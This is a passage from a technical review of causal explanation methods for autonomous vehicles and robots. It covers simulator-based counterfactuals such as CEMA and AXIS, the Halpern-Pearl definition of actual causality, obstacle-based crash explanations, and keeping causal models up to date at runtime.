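One test scene closely resembles our lane change. Vehicle 0, the self-driving car, approaches a junction in the right-hand lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes hard to turn right, while vehicle 2 waits at the junction to let both pass. Vehicle 0 moves into the left lane, and the user asks why.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in early 2025, tested what would happen if vehicle 1 did not cut in, and vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. When it removed vehicle 1 altogether, vehicle 0 again had nothing to avoid. These changes to vehicle 1 revealed the mechanistic cause of the lane change. Its explanation was that vehicle 0 changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, tested what would happen if vehicle 0 stayed where it was. Vehicle 0 would have had to slow down significantly,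 which revealed the purpose of the lane change.

DeepSeek-R1's "exclusively" is too strong, because its tests show that vehicle 0 would not have changed lanes without vehicle 1, but don't show that vehicle 1 was the only cause. Vehicle 0 also needed a gap in the left lane, which the model could have tested by adding a car there. The explanation depends on which tests the language model chooses and how well it uses the results. Llama 3.3, another model in the study, sometimes removed an unrelated vehicle in a late round and then based its explanation on that result alone. Newer language models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but nothing in AXIS prevents them.

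Gyevnár and colleagues explicitly base the published 2026 version of AXIS on the counterfactual effect size model. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) takes a similar approach outside traffic, with a language model that configures a communications network according to an operator's instructions. If the operator asks what would have happened with a different instruction, engineers can usually inspect how the language model would have acted, but they need a simulator to work out how the network would have responded.

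### The causal model inside the simulator

A simulator's prediction of how an autonomous car would respond to a braking vehicle is a causal claim. CEMA and AXIS therefore still use a causal model, even though they don't use a causal graph. Howard and Kunze's SCM, which calculates how vehicles plan and move from one moment to the next, is itself a traffic simulator.

The model in the simulator can also be wrong. IGP2 assumes that other drivers act rationally to reach their destinations. In one AXIS scenario, a driver stops at a junction as if waiting to turn left, then drives straight on and collides with the self-driving car. A forward model based on this assumption would seldom produce that collision, so CEMA might never find its cause.

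One good reply is that a car acts on its own expectations, right or wrong, just as it relied on its risk estimate when it overtook the truck. When CEMA uses the planner's own forward model, it repeats the errors that went into the decision, which is a strength if the passenger wants to know why the car acted as it did. But a collision investigator who asks whether braking would have prevented the crash needs a simulator that models the traffic accurately.

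Even an accurate simulator can fail to produce the counterfactual it is used for. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, studied neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car drove differently. Some developers say their networks can produce counterfactuals. But the usual method gives the network only the video from before the change of action and leaves out what happened next. If a car came out of a side street a moment later, the network has no information about it and may produce a convincing video without it. The method skips abduction, one of the three steps of the standard counterfactual calculation.

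To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues created 186 cases in the CARLA simulator. They ran each scene with the car's actual driving and again with different driving, with the other vehicles behaving the same way in both. A third run left out the key event, such as the car emerging from the side street. They scored each network's video on a scale from 0 (matching the run without the event) to 1 (matching the true counterfactual). Two networks averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers used footage from after the change of action to fill in what the camera would have seen, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The test covered only about a second of driving after the change and assumed the other drivers did not react to it.

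CEMA has the same gap, because it resamples the other vehicles' behaviour after the rewind point. A passenger who asks whether the car would have changed lanes if the car ahead had not slowed is asking about the traffic that was actually there, but CEMA averages over traffic that might have been there. This variation is useful for choosing which cause to mention, since the counterfactual effect size model requires it. To answer what would have happened on this occasion, the simulation should keep whatever the change would not have affected.

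### Hand-chosen features

CEMA's explanations can include only what its features describe. Its driving features cover vehicles' speeds and manoeuvres, but not rain, road signs or pedestrians. If our car changed lanes to avoid a puddle, CEMA would have to explain the lane change by the movements of other vehicles. The designers also choose the thresholds, such as how much slower a vehicle must be to count as "slower than us".

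Gyevnar and colleagues reply that every automatic explanation system has to translate its data into terms that people understand. The ranking procedure works the same way for any features, so engineers can replace the list without changing anything else. Adding a feature is also easier than adding a variable to an SCM, because nobody has to specify what influences the feature. This is a fair reply, but CEMA still has the same limit as the robots that learn from operating data, whose designers also had to guess which variables might matter.

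AXIS relaxes the limit a little, because its language model can use anything in the written description of the scene and can choose its own words. But people designed the higher-level manoeuvres it uses, and its four queries only add, remove, redirect or inspect vehicles, so it can't test what would have happened on a dry road.

### Correlation across simulations

CEMA finds features that correlate with the action, but never changes a feature to test its effect. Even for its answer about vehicle 3, it found a simulation in which the vehicle went straight rather than making the vehicle do so. Quillien and Lucas define the size of an effect by intervention, and point out that correlation gives the same result only if the action does not influence the supposed cause and nothing else influences both.

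Simulated traffic can break the first condition. Once our car is in the left lane, it can speed up, so the vehicle it has passed will be "slower than us" even if that vehicle never slowed down. The feature would then predict the lane change well, even though the lane change partly caused it. In one of CEMA's sample conversations, the passenger asks why changing lanes saves time, and CEMA answers that vehicle 1 "will be slower than us". That answer was reasonable because vehicle 1 was braking, but the regression alone could not have established it.

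The teleological calculation has a related problem. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. But in the simulations, the planner changes lanes mainly when the car ahead slows, rather than at random. Suppose the second set of simulations divides in the same way as the first, with these average trip times.

| | Our car changes lanes | Our car stays in its lane |
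|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows | 32 seconds (54 runs) | 45 seconds (6 runs) |
| Car ahead keeps its speed | 28 seconds (4 runs) | 29 seconds (36 runs) |
| All runs | 31.7 seconds | 31.3 seconds |

Changing lanes saves time in both kinds of traffic, but it looks slightly slower in the bottom row because most of the runs without a lane change had no slow vehicle to hold the car up. CEMA reduces the risk of this error by rewinding only to the moment before the action, when the car ahead may already be slowing in every simulation. Some risk remains because the car ahead can still behave differently after that point.

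The remedy is to intervene inside the simulator, for example by making the car ahead keep its speed and then counting the lane changes. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) argues for this approach because experiments with real traffic are too dangerous, and methods that only observe traffic need plentiful data and stable relationships. Howard and colleagues apply it by planning a driver's manoeuvre with and without another car's action. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) applies it to a neural network that plans from a list of the objects around the car. The researchers remove each object from a CARLA scene in turn and treat the change in driving as the measure of that object's importance. AXIS also intervenes, through its "remove" and "what if" queries.

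Testing every feature by intervention takes many simulations. When Gyevnar and colleagues put 20 vehicles in one scene, CEMA had 180 features, and intervening on each with 100 simulations would take 18,000 in total. Measuring correlations takes only the original 100. A sensible compromise would be to shortlist a few features by correlation and test those by intervention.

AXIS runs only one simulation per query to save computation, which makes its answers less reliable when the simulator is partly random. In the 100-simulation example, our car changed lanes in 4 of the 40 runs in which the car ahead kept its speed. If AXIS's single simulation happened to be one of those four, the language model would conclude that the other car's slowing made no difference.

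Removing one vehicle at a time can also miss a cause when either of two vehicles would have been enough on its own, as with the oncoming car and the emergency vehicle at the roadworks. If two slow vehicles were in front of our car, CEMA would do better than AXIS. Only one of them is slow in some of CEMA's simulations, so both would receive some weight.

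## The view that a formal definition of cause must come first

MAB-EX gives both the oncoming car and the emergency vehicle as reasons for the stop at the roadworks, but neither is a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Engineers cannot say which answer is correct until they decide what counts as a cause. Some researchers therefore want to start from a formal definition of an actual cause, an event that caused an outcome in a particular case.

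Other methods use their own working tests for what counts as a cause. The cube-stacking robot searches for a change that makes success likely, while CEMA looks for a large regression weight. These tests can give different answers about the same event, and without a formal definition nobody can show which answer is wrong. A definition also lets researchers prove claims about causes. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023), for example, proves that its algorithm's output is an actual cause of the system's failure to meet a requirement, given the model that the paper constructs.

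### The Halpern-Pearl conditions

The law often uses the but-for test, by which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. A backup component is enough to defeat this test. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, our car's main controller brakes, and the car stops. The car also has a backup controller that brakes if the main one does not. Let A stand for "the main controller brakes", B for "the backup is switched on", K for "the backup brakes" and S for "the car stops":

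K = B and not A

S = A or K

Here A = 1, B = 1, K = 0 and S = 1. If the main controller had not braked, the backup would have, and the car would still have stopped. The but-for test therefore implies that the main controller did not cause the car to stop, even though it alone applied the brakes.

The best-known remedy is a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version, which most of the recent work on autonomous systems follows. Let M be an SCM, u the values that come from outside it in this case, and φ the outcome. An event X = x, which may involve several variables, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

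- AC1: X = x and φ both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had stayed at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and case on its left. The square brackets contain an intervention, written do(X = x′, W = w) in the earlier notation, and ¬ means "not".

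If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 handles backups by letting us hold other variables at their actual values. The backup did not brake, so we can hold K at 0. Setting A to 0 then gives S = 0, so the main controller's braking is an actual cause. Having the backup switched on is not a cause, because A stays at 1 and the car stops whatever we do to B. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

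At the roadworks, neither vehicle alone is an actual cause, because removing one leaves the other blocking the way. Removing both lets the driver through, so the pair is the cause and each vehicle is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes in this version. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, apply the previous version to a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone, and that version counts each as a cause. Under either version, both vehicles belong in the explanation, which gives MAB-EX's answer the justification it lacked.

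Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and researchers still disagree about which to use. This weakens the claim that the definition must come first, but a written definition at least lets critics find its mistakes. Critics produced counterexamples to the 2001 version and to its 2005 successor, and Halpern changed the definition in response.

### Switching obstacles on and off

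*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated car that must follow a winding track without hitting any round obstacles. A neural network steers the car using images from a laser scanner. The researchers treat the network as a black box, so they need no access to its internal calculations.

The causal model has one variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is absent. A final variable records whether the same crash happens again. The simulator can determine this variable's value for any selection of obstacles by running the car with them, so nobody has to write an equation for it.

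The researchers had to define "the same crash." If any crash counted, the explanation might describe a different accident, since removing one obstacle can send the car into another. If the car had to follow exactly the same path, the slightest change would count as a new outcome and no explanation would exist. They therefore treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle in both. They also allow an explanation to include only obstacles that the car had observed before it crashed, to rule out obstacles further down the track.

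An explanation in this work is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the smallest such sets typically contained two or three obstacles. An engineer could therefore study a much simpler scene than the one where the car crashed.

### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

In a later paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, the same group (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation, because a set of obstacles that reproduces a crash may be little help in preventing it. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that causes the same crash when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

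In their example, the car hits obstacle 6.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation of the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so that pair is a necessary explanation, although the pair could not cause the crash alone. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the car from hitting it, but an engineer would learn very little from this. In their experiments, the researchers therefore treat the obstacle that the car hits as immovable.

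A necessary explanation meets the Halpern-Pearl conditions with an empty W, the set of variables held at their actual values. Holding the other obstacles in place makes no difference, because they do not react when one disappears.

Engineers could work out the necessary sets from the sufficient ones if adding an obstacle never prevented the crash. The crash would then happen whenever at least one complete sufficient set was on the track, so preventing it would mean removing at least one obstacle from every sufficient set. If {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are the only sufficient sets, the minimal ways to do this are to remove 5, to remove 6, or to remove both 1 and 3.

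This rule can fail because a controller reacts to every obstacle it detects. An extra obstacle may make the car swerve early and miss the place where it would have crashed. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains an example, without drawing attention to this point. The only sufficient set in the scene is {7, 8, 9}, so under the rule only removing 7, 8 or 9 should prevent the crash. Yet removing obstacle 0 or 5 also prevents it, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still there. Engineers therefore have to test removals in the full scene.

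In the tests, a removal counts as successful if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it then hits a different obstacle. Anyone planning a repair should also check that the car reaches the end of the track.

### Ranking obstacles by responsibility

A set of n obstacles has 2ⁿ possible selections, or more than half a million for 19 obstacles. The researchers shorten the search by estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility. This is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that includes the obstacle, or 0 if no such explanation exists. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash scores 1, and one that must be removed along with one other scores 1/2.

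To find a necessary explanation, the algorithm first removes random groups of obstacles and runs the simulator after each removal. It keeps the groups whose removal prevented the crash, discards any that contain a smaller such group, and scores the obstacles in the rest. It then removes obstacles from the full scene in order of their scores until the crash no longer happens. Finally, it searches among the removed obstacles for a smaller set whose removal still prevents the crash. Inaccurate scores slow the search but cannot make the answer wrong, provided that the car would not crash on an empty track.

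Elimelech and colleagues had used a similar ranking to find sufficient explanations. On tracks with 15 obstacles, it reduced the median number of simulation runs from 1,152 to 399, including 200 runs to estimate the scores. With only six obstacles, trying every selection took 64 runs and the ranked method took 237, so the ranking saves runs only in crowded scenes.

For necessary explanations, Yaacov and colleagues tested 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles. The ranking reduced the number of runs in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 447 runs to 97. On a curved road with 19 obstacles in MetaDrive, the more demanding simulator, it fell only from 340 to 324.

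They also used necessary explanations to generate counterfactuals. In this test, a counterfactual was a scene as close as possible to the original in which the car avoids the crash. Their method uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random search and with DeCaF, which learns a model of the system from earlier successes and failures and uses that model to guide the search.

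In the simpler simulator, random search also avoided every crash, so the benefit of the explanations was that the obstacles had to move less. On one long, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the method's average change was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random search. Success rates differed more in MetaDrive, where the method avoided 15 of 20 crashes on a straight road with 19 obstacles and a limit of 200 runs, compared with 6 for DeCaF and 7 for random search. With 400 runs, the method took about 7 to 27 minutes on average, depending on the track, which was similar to random search and nearly always faster than DeCaF.

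This is good evidence that necessary explanations identify changes that work. This method leaves all the other obstacles where they were, whereas the milk-carton robot's recovery test also redrew the other parts of the plan.

### Faults inside a robot's neural network

An explanation that lists obstacles does not help an engineer repair the controller. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) applies the Halpern-Pearl definition to robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The variables are the network's internal components. To intervene, Ko changes one component and reruns the whole episode in a simulator.

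Ko's example is a robot that moves at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. An incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres. Three components determine its acceleration:

acceleration = −2h(1 − s) + g

The robot has detected the person, so the hazard signal h is 1, but the suppressor s is also 1 and blocks the braking that h should trigger. The drive g accelerates the robot whenever its speed v drops below 1 metre per second, according to g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v). The robot never slows, so g stays at 0, and the incident occurs after 1.7 seconds.

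If an investigator sets s to 0 throughout the episode, the robot brakes, but the drive starts pushing it forward as it slows. The braking and the drive balance at half a metre per second, when 4(1 − v) = 2, and the robot still gets too close after 3.3 seconds. The suppressor is therefore not a cause under the but-for test. Under AC2, the investigator can also hold g at its actual value of 0. The robot then stops in time, which makes the suppressor an actual cause. Its responsibility is 1/2, because Ko's version of the score also counts components that the investigator has to hold fixed.

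Existing methods for studying neural networks can miss this. One common technique replaces an internal value at a single moment and measures the immediate effect on the output. It would show strong braking at that moment, but in the full episode the incident would come only 0.1 seconds later. Another technique shows that the network represents the hazard, but not why the robot failed to brake.

Ko sets four requirements for a proper test. The investigator must be able to change components at any time step, use only values that some real series of observations could produce, search for the right components to hold fixed in each incident, and judge the result by whether the incident still happens. None of the six families of methods Ko reviews meets all four.

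Ko's own example fits the second requirement poorly. Holding g at 0 creates a slow robot with an idle drive, a combination that this controller would never produce, and Ko accepts that such evidence is weaker. The verdict alone is also a poor guide to repair. If an engineer fixed only the suppressor, the robot would still drive up to people, so the engineer has to change the drive as well. Ko's position paper has no experiments on real robots and assumes a deterministic simulator that can replay the incident accurately.

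### Exponential search

The main technical objection is that no known method for finding exact causes is fast in every case. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a real system may have thousands.

Samuel Reyd's doctoral research at Télécom Paris addresses this problem for smart buildings and power grids. *Open Multi-Scale Self-Explanations for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) summarises the thesis, which aims for systems that can themselves explain surprising or unwanted events at several levels of detail. The thesis contributes a plan for building causal models of such systems, a method for generating explanations, an algorithm for finding actual causes and a way to select the causes that matter to the user. Combining these parts into one working system remains future work.

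The algorithm in *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) needs a way, usually a simulator, to test whether the outcome would still happen after a given change. It also needs a rule of thumb for how close each change comes to preventing the outcome. It tries single changes first, keeps the most promising, and extends them by changing another variable or holding one at its actual value. Keeping more candidates makes the results more complete but the search slower.

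If the causal graph is available, a second algorithm works backwards from the outcome, looking for causes among its direct causes, then among the direct causes of those, and so on. The exact version provably finds every actual cause. In a test on a model of attackers trying to obtain a computer's master key, it found all the causes in an average of 0.02 seconds with two attackers, 0.15 with five and 1.23 with ten.

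These times depend on having the right graph. In tests on 300 small random models, adding false arrows only increased the computation needed. Removing up to one true arrow into each variable reduced the share of models the algorithm solved completely from 100 to 40 per cent. This is a serious risk for a robot that learns its graph from data, since causal discovery can miss arrows.

Another approach uses general-purpose logic solvers. *Actual Causality Canvas* (Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, 2020) reports answers in less than 6 seconds for models with 8,000 variables, but each variable can only be on or off, and someone must supply every equation.

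Approximation and structure therefore make many searches practical, though they don't remove the worst case. The lack of realistic tests is a bigger problem. As far as Reyd and colleagues know, nobody has yet written an SCM of a real system whose actual causes are known, so researchers can check these algorithms only on artificial models.

### The choice of variables

A formal definition can look more objective than it is, because the modeller decides which variables can be causes. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with a traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the motorway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. The modeller can support any of these answers by choosing suitable variables.

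The crash experiments have the same limitation. The analysis considers only the obstacles as possible causes, so it can never identify the neural controller as a cause, although a better controller might have steered around all of them. It cannot identify the track's shape as a cause either, because the shape stays fixed.

Sometimes the modeller's assumptions almost determine the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed flight logs from a drone that lost height after its path-planning and path-following software modules failed. Their model contained a rule that a failure to follow the path takes priority over a failure to plan it, because the path-following module is closer to the drone's physical movements. The analysis accordingly identified the path-following module as the cause. Nobody could check this answer because the logs did not record the true cause.

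Halpern and Hitchcock reply that only the choice of variables is subjective. Once the modeller has chosen them, the equations describe what would happen under each intervention, which other people can test. They add that modellers must be able to justify their choices, as a lawyer must when arguing in court that faulty brakes caused an accident. This is a good answer for the simulated car, where anyone can remove obstacles 1 and 3 and watch the result. It is weaker for the drone, because the modellers based the priority rule on their judgement rather than on an experiment.

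Better variables can also improve an explanation. In the scene where obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were sufficient, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevented the crash, so all five had a responsibility of 1. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues replaced the on-off variables with positions and changed the score to 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. The scores became 0.90 for obstacle 8, 0.66 for 9, 0.55 for 7, 0.38 for 5 and 0.36 for 0. A change of about 0.11 units was enough for obstacle 8, compared with about 1.8 for obstacle 0. The new ranking puts the three sufficient obstacles first, and it reduced the number of simulation runs in further tests, but it depends on how the modeller measures distance.

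Even with agreed variables, the definition may give more causes than a passenger wants. In our lane change, the slowing car and the gap both count as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock would add information about what is normal, and consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Under this rule, if someone leaves work at the usual time, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home late, the cause is the traffic, not the failure to leave early.

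### Explanations after the event

Most of this work explains a failure after it has happened, whereas a passenger may want an explanation during the journey. The crash analyses also need a simulator that can replay the scene many times. Their 400 runs take 7 to 27 minutes, or about one to four seconds each. Reyd and colleagues' model of ten attackers needed about 60,000 evaluations, which took 1.23 seconds because each one only required solving simple equations. Running the driving simulators 60,000 times would take between 17 hours and nearly three days.

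Elimelech and colleagues point out that engineers can look for failures in simulation and explain them before the system goes into service. Yaacov and colleagues add that repair could begin as soon as a failure occurs, for example with human help, so the system can finish its task. A stranded delivery robot might ask someone to move two particular boxes, and a wait of several minutes could be acceptable. Neither reply helps a passenger who asks about a lane change that has just happened.

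In *CIRCE*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2024) attribute the delay to models of the entire system, which engineers often build in advance and which require heavy computation when a user asks a question. They propose a scalable method for answering such questions at runtime. For a car, a small model of the planner's latest decision would be the most promising place to apply the definition, because the car could evaluate the model's equations much faster than it could replay the traffic.

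## Can the causal model be kept up to date while the system runs?

A car that explains itself with a stored causal model needs that model to match its current software and surroundings. Schwammberger and Klös think a system can keep the model up to date by revising the affected parts during operation. Gyevnar and colleagues doubt that this would work in busy traffic, where a structural causal model might need recomputing very often. They run new simulations for each question instead.

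### A lane-change rule that has gone out of date

Suppose our car follows the rule C = L and G, and its causal model contains the same equation. A software update then lets the car prepare for turns. Let R stand for "the route requires the left lane". The new rule is

C = (L and G) or R

If R is 1 and there is no gap, the car slows down until one opens. Nobody changes the causal model, so it still contains the old equation.

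| Car ahead slows (L) | Gap (G) | Route requires left lane (R) | Old model's prediction | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Changes lanes | Changes lanes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays | Changes lanes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Changes lanes | Changes lanes |

In the second row the prediction fails, so a system that compares predictions with actions can detect that something is wrong. In the third row the prediction is correct but the explanation is not. The car would tell the passenger that it changed lanes because the car ahead slowed, and that it would otherwise have stayed in its lane. But it would have changed lanes anyway because of the route.

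How soon a monitor detects the fault depends on the traffic. If the car ahead slows 10 per cent of the time, and there is a gap half the time whether or not it slows, both happen together 5 per cent of the time. The old model would then fail to predict 95 per cent of the lane changes that the route requires, and the monitor would detect this within a few trips. But traffic often slows just before a busy turn, where our car also needs the left lane. If L, G and R nearly always occur together, the old model could go on predicting lane changes well for months while explaining them badly.

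The system therefore has to test its counterfactuals as well as its predictions, for example by rerunning the current planning software as if the car ahead had kept its speed.

### From mismatch to revised model

Revision starts with a sign that the model may be wrong. Schwammberger and Klös point to software updates and to situations that the system cannot explain. In our example, the software update is the most useful sign because the system can react to it before the car changes lanes under the new rule. The system gets no such notice of a worn tyre or a new road layout, so it has to detect their effects.

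Marfil and colleagues describe a robot, developed by Bustos and others, that compares what it perceives with an internal simulation as it follows the people it assists. When the two differ, the robot searches for a cause and may acquire a new concept.

The system then has to locate the fault. If our car changes lanes when L = 0, the radar may have missed a slowing car, in which case the equation is correct and only the value of L is wrong. If the radar was right, the system can look for what the unexpected lane changes have in common. Here they all happened when the route required the left lane. Rerunning the planner with a different route and the same traffic would confirm that R matters. This search works only if the car records its route.

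The next step is to revise the model, which in our example takes a structural update that adds a new variable R and an arrow from R to C. Schwammberger and Klös suggest that graph transformation rules, which specify exactly how parts of a diagram may be added or removed, could automate such changes.

The system should check the new model before using it. The rule C = G or R also fits every row of the table, but it would give the passenger wrong answers about the car ahead. To rule it out, the system needs a case with a gap, no slowing car and no need for the left lane. The wrong rule predicts a lane change in that case, but the car stays in its lane. The system should also keep a dated copy of the old model for investigators.

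### How much old data to keep

Updating parameters looks easier, but the system still has to decide how far back to look. Suppose a robot's gripper slipped in 2 of its first 100 lifts. Then the rubber pads wore down, and it slipped in 8 of the next 20. Pooling all the data gives

(2 + 8) / (100 + 20) = 8.3 per cent

The recent lifts alone give 8/20, or 40 per cent. If the robot drops a parcel, the pooled figure makes a slip look unlikely, so the robot may wrongly attribute the fall to something else, such as the parcel's weight.

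The recent figure is closer to the truth but much less certain. With only 20 lifts, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. A compromise is to give old data less weight. Counting each old lift as a tenth of a new one gives 8.2 slips in 30 lifts, or 27 per cent.

Eight slips in 20 lifts are clear evidence of a change, because the chance of so many at the old rate of 2 per cent is less than one in 100 million. One slip in 20 lifts would be weak evidence, since it would happen about a third of the time even with good pads. A robot that revised its model after every surprise would therefore mostly be reacting to chance, but if it waited for overwhelming evidence, it would give outdated explanations in the meantime.

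Even updating the slip rate to 40 per cent may be the wrong kind of correction. Suppose that 8 of the 20 recent parcels were wet, and that the gripper slipped on all of those and on none of the dry ones. The slip rate is then 100 per cent for wet parcels and zero for dry ones, so the model needs a variable for wetness.

Castri and colleagues use only the new data when they adapt their robot's model to a real building, which makes sense because the old data came from a simulator. They record two minutes per scenario at ten readings a second, which gives about 1,200 readings, but most nearly repeat the one before because people hardly move in a tenth of a second. The model still predicted crowd density satisfactorily when the researchers kept far fewer readings per second. Recording for longer would add more information than recording faster, especially about crowds that form only at certain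 times of day.

### Detecting and classifying mismatches

Researchers have made more progress on detecting mismatches than on repairing models. *Anomaly Detection and Classification to enable Self-Explainability of Autonomous Systems* (Ziesche, Klös and Glesner, 2021) presents a method that detects behaviour a user would not anticipate and sorts it into classes with similar reasons, which narrows down a very large number of possible causes. According to Beyer and colleagues, the method uses a recurrent neural network, which suits sequences of readings, and chooses from a list of causes it was trained on. The proof of concept used a model car.

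The fixed list limits what the classifier can do after an update. If "the route requires the left lane" is not on the list, the network can flag the lane change as unusual but cannot give the right cause. If the car ahead also slows, the network may not flag the lane change at all, because changing lanes then looks normal. Ziesche and colleagues describe their method as a first step, and it does not revise a causal model.

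The 2026 framework of Alkhiyami and colleagues, which explained why a wind turbine did not follow its park's instructions, goes further and identifies the condition that caused the mismatch. In a second example, a traffic controller instructs two cars to proceed, but the first car brakes. The algorithm finds that the controller's expectation conflicts with the car's assumption that a pedestrian is ahead, and returns the pedestrian as the explanation.

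This is a good explanation if the models are right. However, the algorithm treats the controller's model and expectations as fixed, and looks for the source of the conflict only among the cars' assumptions. If a software update had changed how the cars respond and the controller's model was out of date, the algorithm could not show that the controller's model needed revising. Alkhiyami and colleagues suggest that future versions could explain inconsistencies in other parts of the models and describe how to transform them, which would bring the method closer to revising the models.

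### Runtime models with a memory

A system that revises its model also needs a record of the information it had and the actions it took earlier. Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and Bencomo (2021), in *From a Series of (Un)fortunate Events to Global Explainability*, built such a record for simulated airborne base stations, which restore mobile coverage when masts on the ground fail. The stations learn by trial and error where to fly to connect as many users as possible.

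The software keeps a runtime model, an abstract description of the system's current state, and treats each change to it as an event. It filters out events irrelevant to the explanation and groups the rest. For example, it can combine the creation of an object and its deletion one step later into a "temporary occurrence". The result is a graph that shows developers how the system behaved over time. Developers write the filtering patterns in advance and can change them while the system runs.

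*Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Parra Ullauri, 2022) describes software that stores the whole sequence of runtime models in a database that can be searched by time. The record links the system's decisions to its goals and observations, and supports explanations during operation and after a failure. When storage or time is short, the software keeps only the events that match chosen patterns, so an event that an investigator later needs may be missing.

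In the lane-change example, if such a history included the route and the planner's reasons, an engineer could see that the route had played a part even while the causal model still omitted it. But the arrows in the 2021 event graph show only the order of events, as an ordinary log does. The method keeps the record current, and the developer still has to work out the causes or rely on any reasons the planner has logged.

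### Building a new model for each question

Running new simulations avoids some of these problems. If CEMA, the method of Gyevnar and colleagues, runs the same planning software as the car, a software update changes both the car and the simulations. Suppose a passenger asks about the lane change in the third row of the table. Because the route requires the left lane, our car changes lanes in all 100 simulations, whatever the car ahead does, so CEMA would not give the slowing car as the cause.

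CEMA could not give the right cause either, because its features describe how vehicles move, not what the route requires. No answer is better than a false one, but the passenger still doesn't know why the car moved over. An engineer would have to add a feature for the route, just as they would have to add R to a stored SCM.

The simulations also depend on a stored forward model, which can go out of date. If a simulator is still set to make the gripper slip in 2 per cent of lifts, 100 new simulations will contain about two slips, however worn the pads are.

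Gyevnar and colleagues tested how much errors in the forward model matter by gradually replacing the planner's predictions about other vehicles with a uniform distribution, in which every destination and path was equally likely. The importance of each cause hardly changed, which suggests that the explanations tolerate poor predictions of where other drivers are going. They did not test a simulator that wrongly models the autonomous car's own decisions, since the same planner drove that car in every test.

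Rebuilding is therefore safer after a change to the car's software, provided the simulator runs the new version. When the outside world changes, both approaches need data to capture the change.

### How long an answer takes

Speed also matters in choosing between the two, because a passenger will not wait long for an explanation. The published times come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

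| Method | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grundt and colleagues' traffic monitors | Under 0.001 seconds | Recognising a situation that has a prepared display |
| Castri and colleagues' mobile robot | About 0.12 seconds | One query about crowds and battery use, on a map with 29 locations |
| Alkhiyami and colleagues, traffic | 0.07 to 0.60 seconds | Explaining a mismatch with 1 to 10 vehicles |
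| Alkhiyami and colleagues, turbine | 0.22 to 71.5 seconds | Explaining a mismatch with 10 to 31 internal turbine states |
| Reyd and colleagues' backward search | 0.02 to 1.23 seconds | Finding every cause in a model with 2 to 10 attackers |
| Yaacov and colleagues' crash analysis | 7 to 27 minutes | Using 400 simulator runs to find a similar scene without the crash |

Methods that query a stored model mostly answer in about a second or less, but a more detailed model can take much longer. In the turbine example, using about three times as many states and four times as many time steps made the calculation 325 times slower. Adding vehicles increased computing time much less, with ten vehicles taking less than nine times as long as one.

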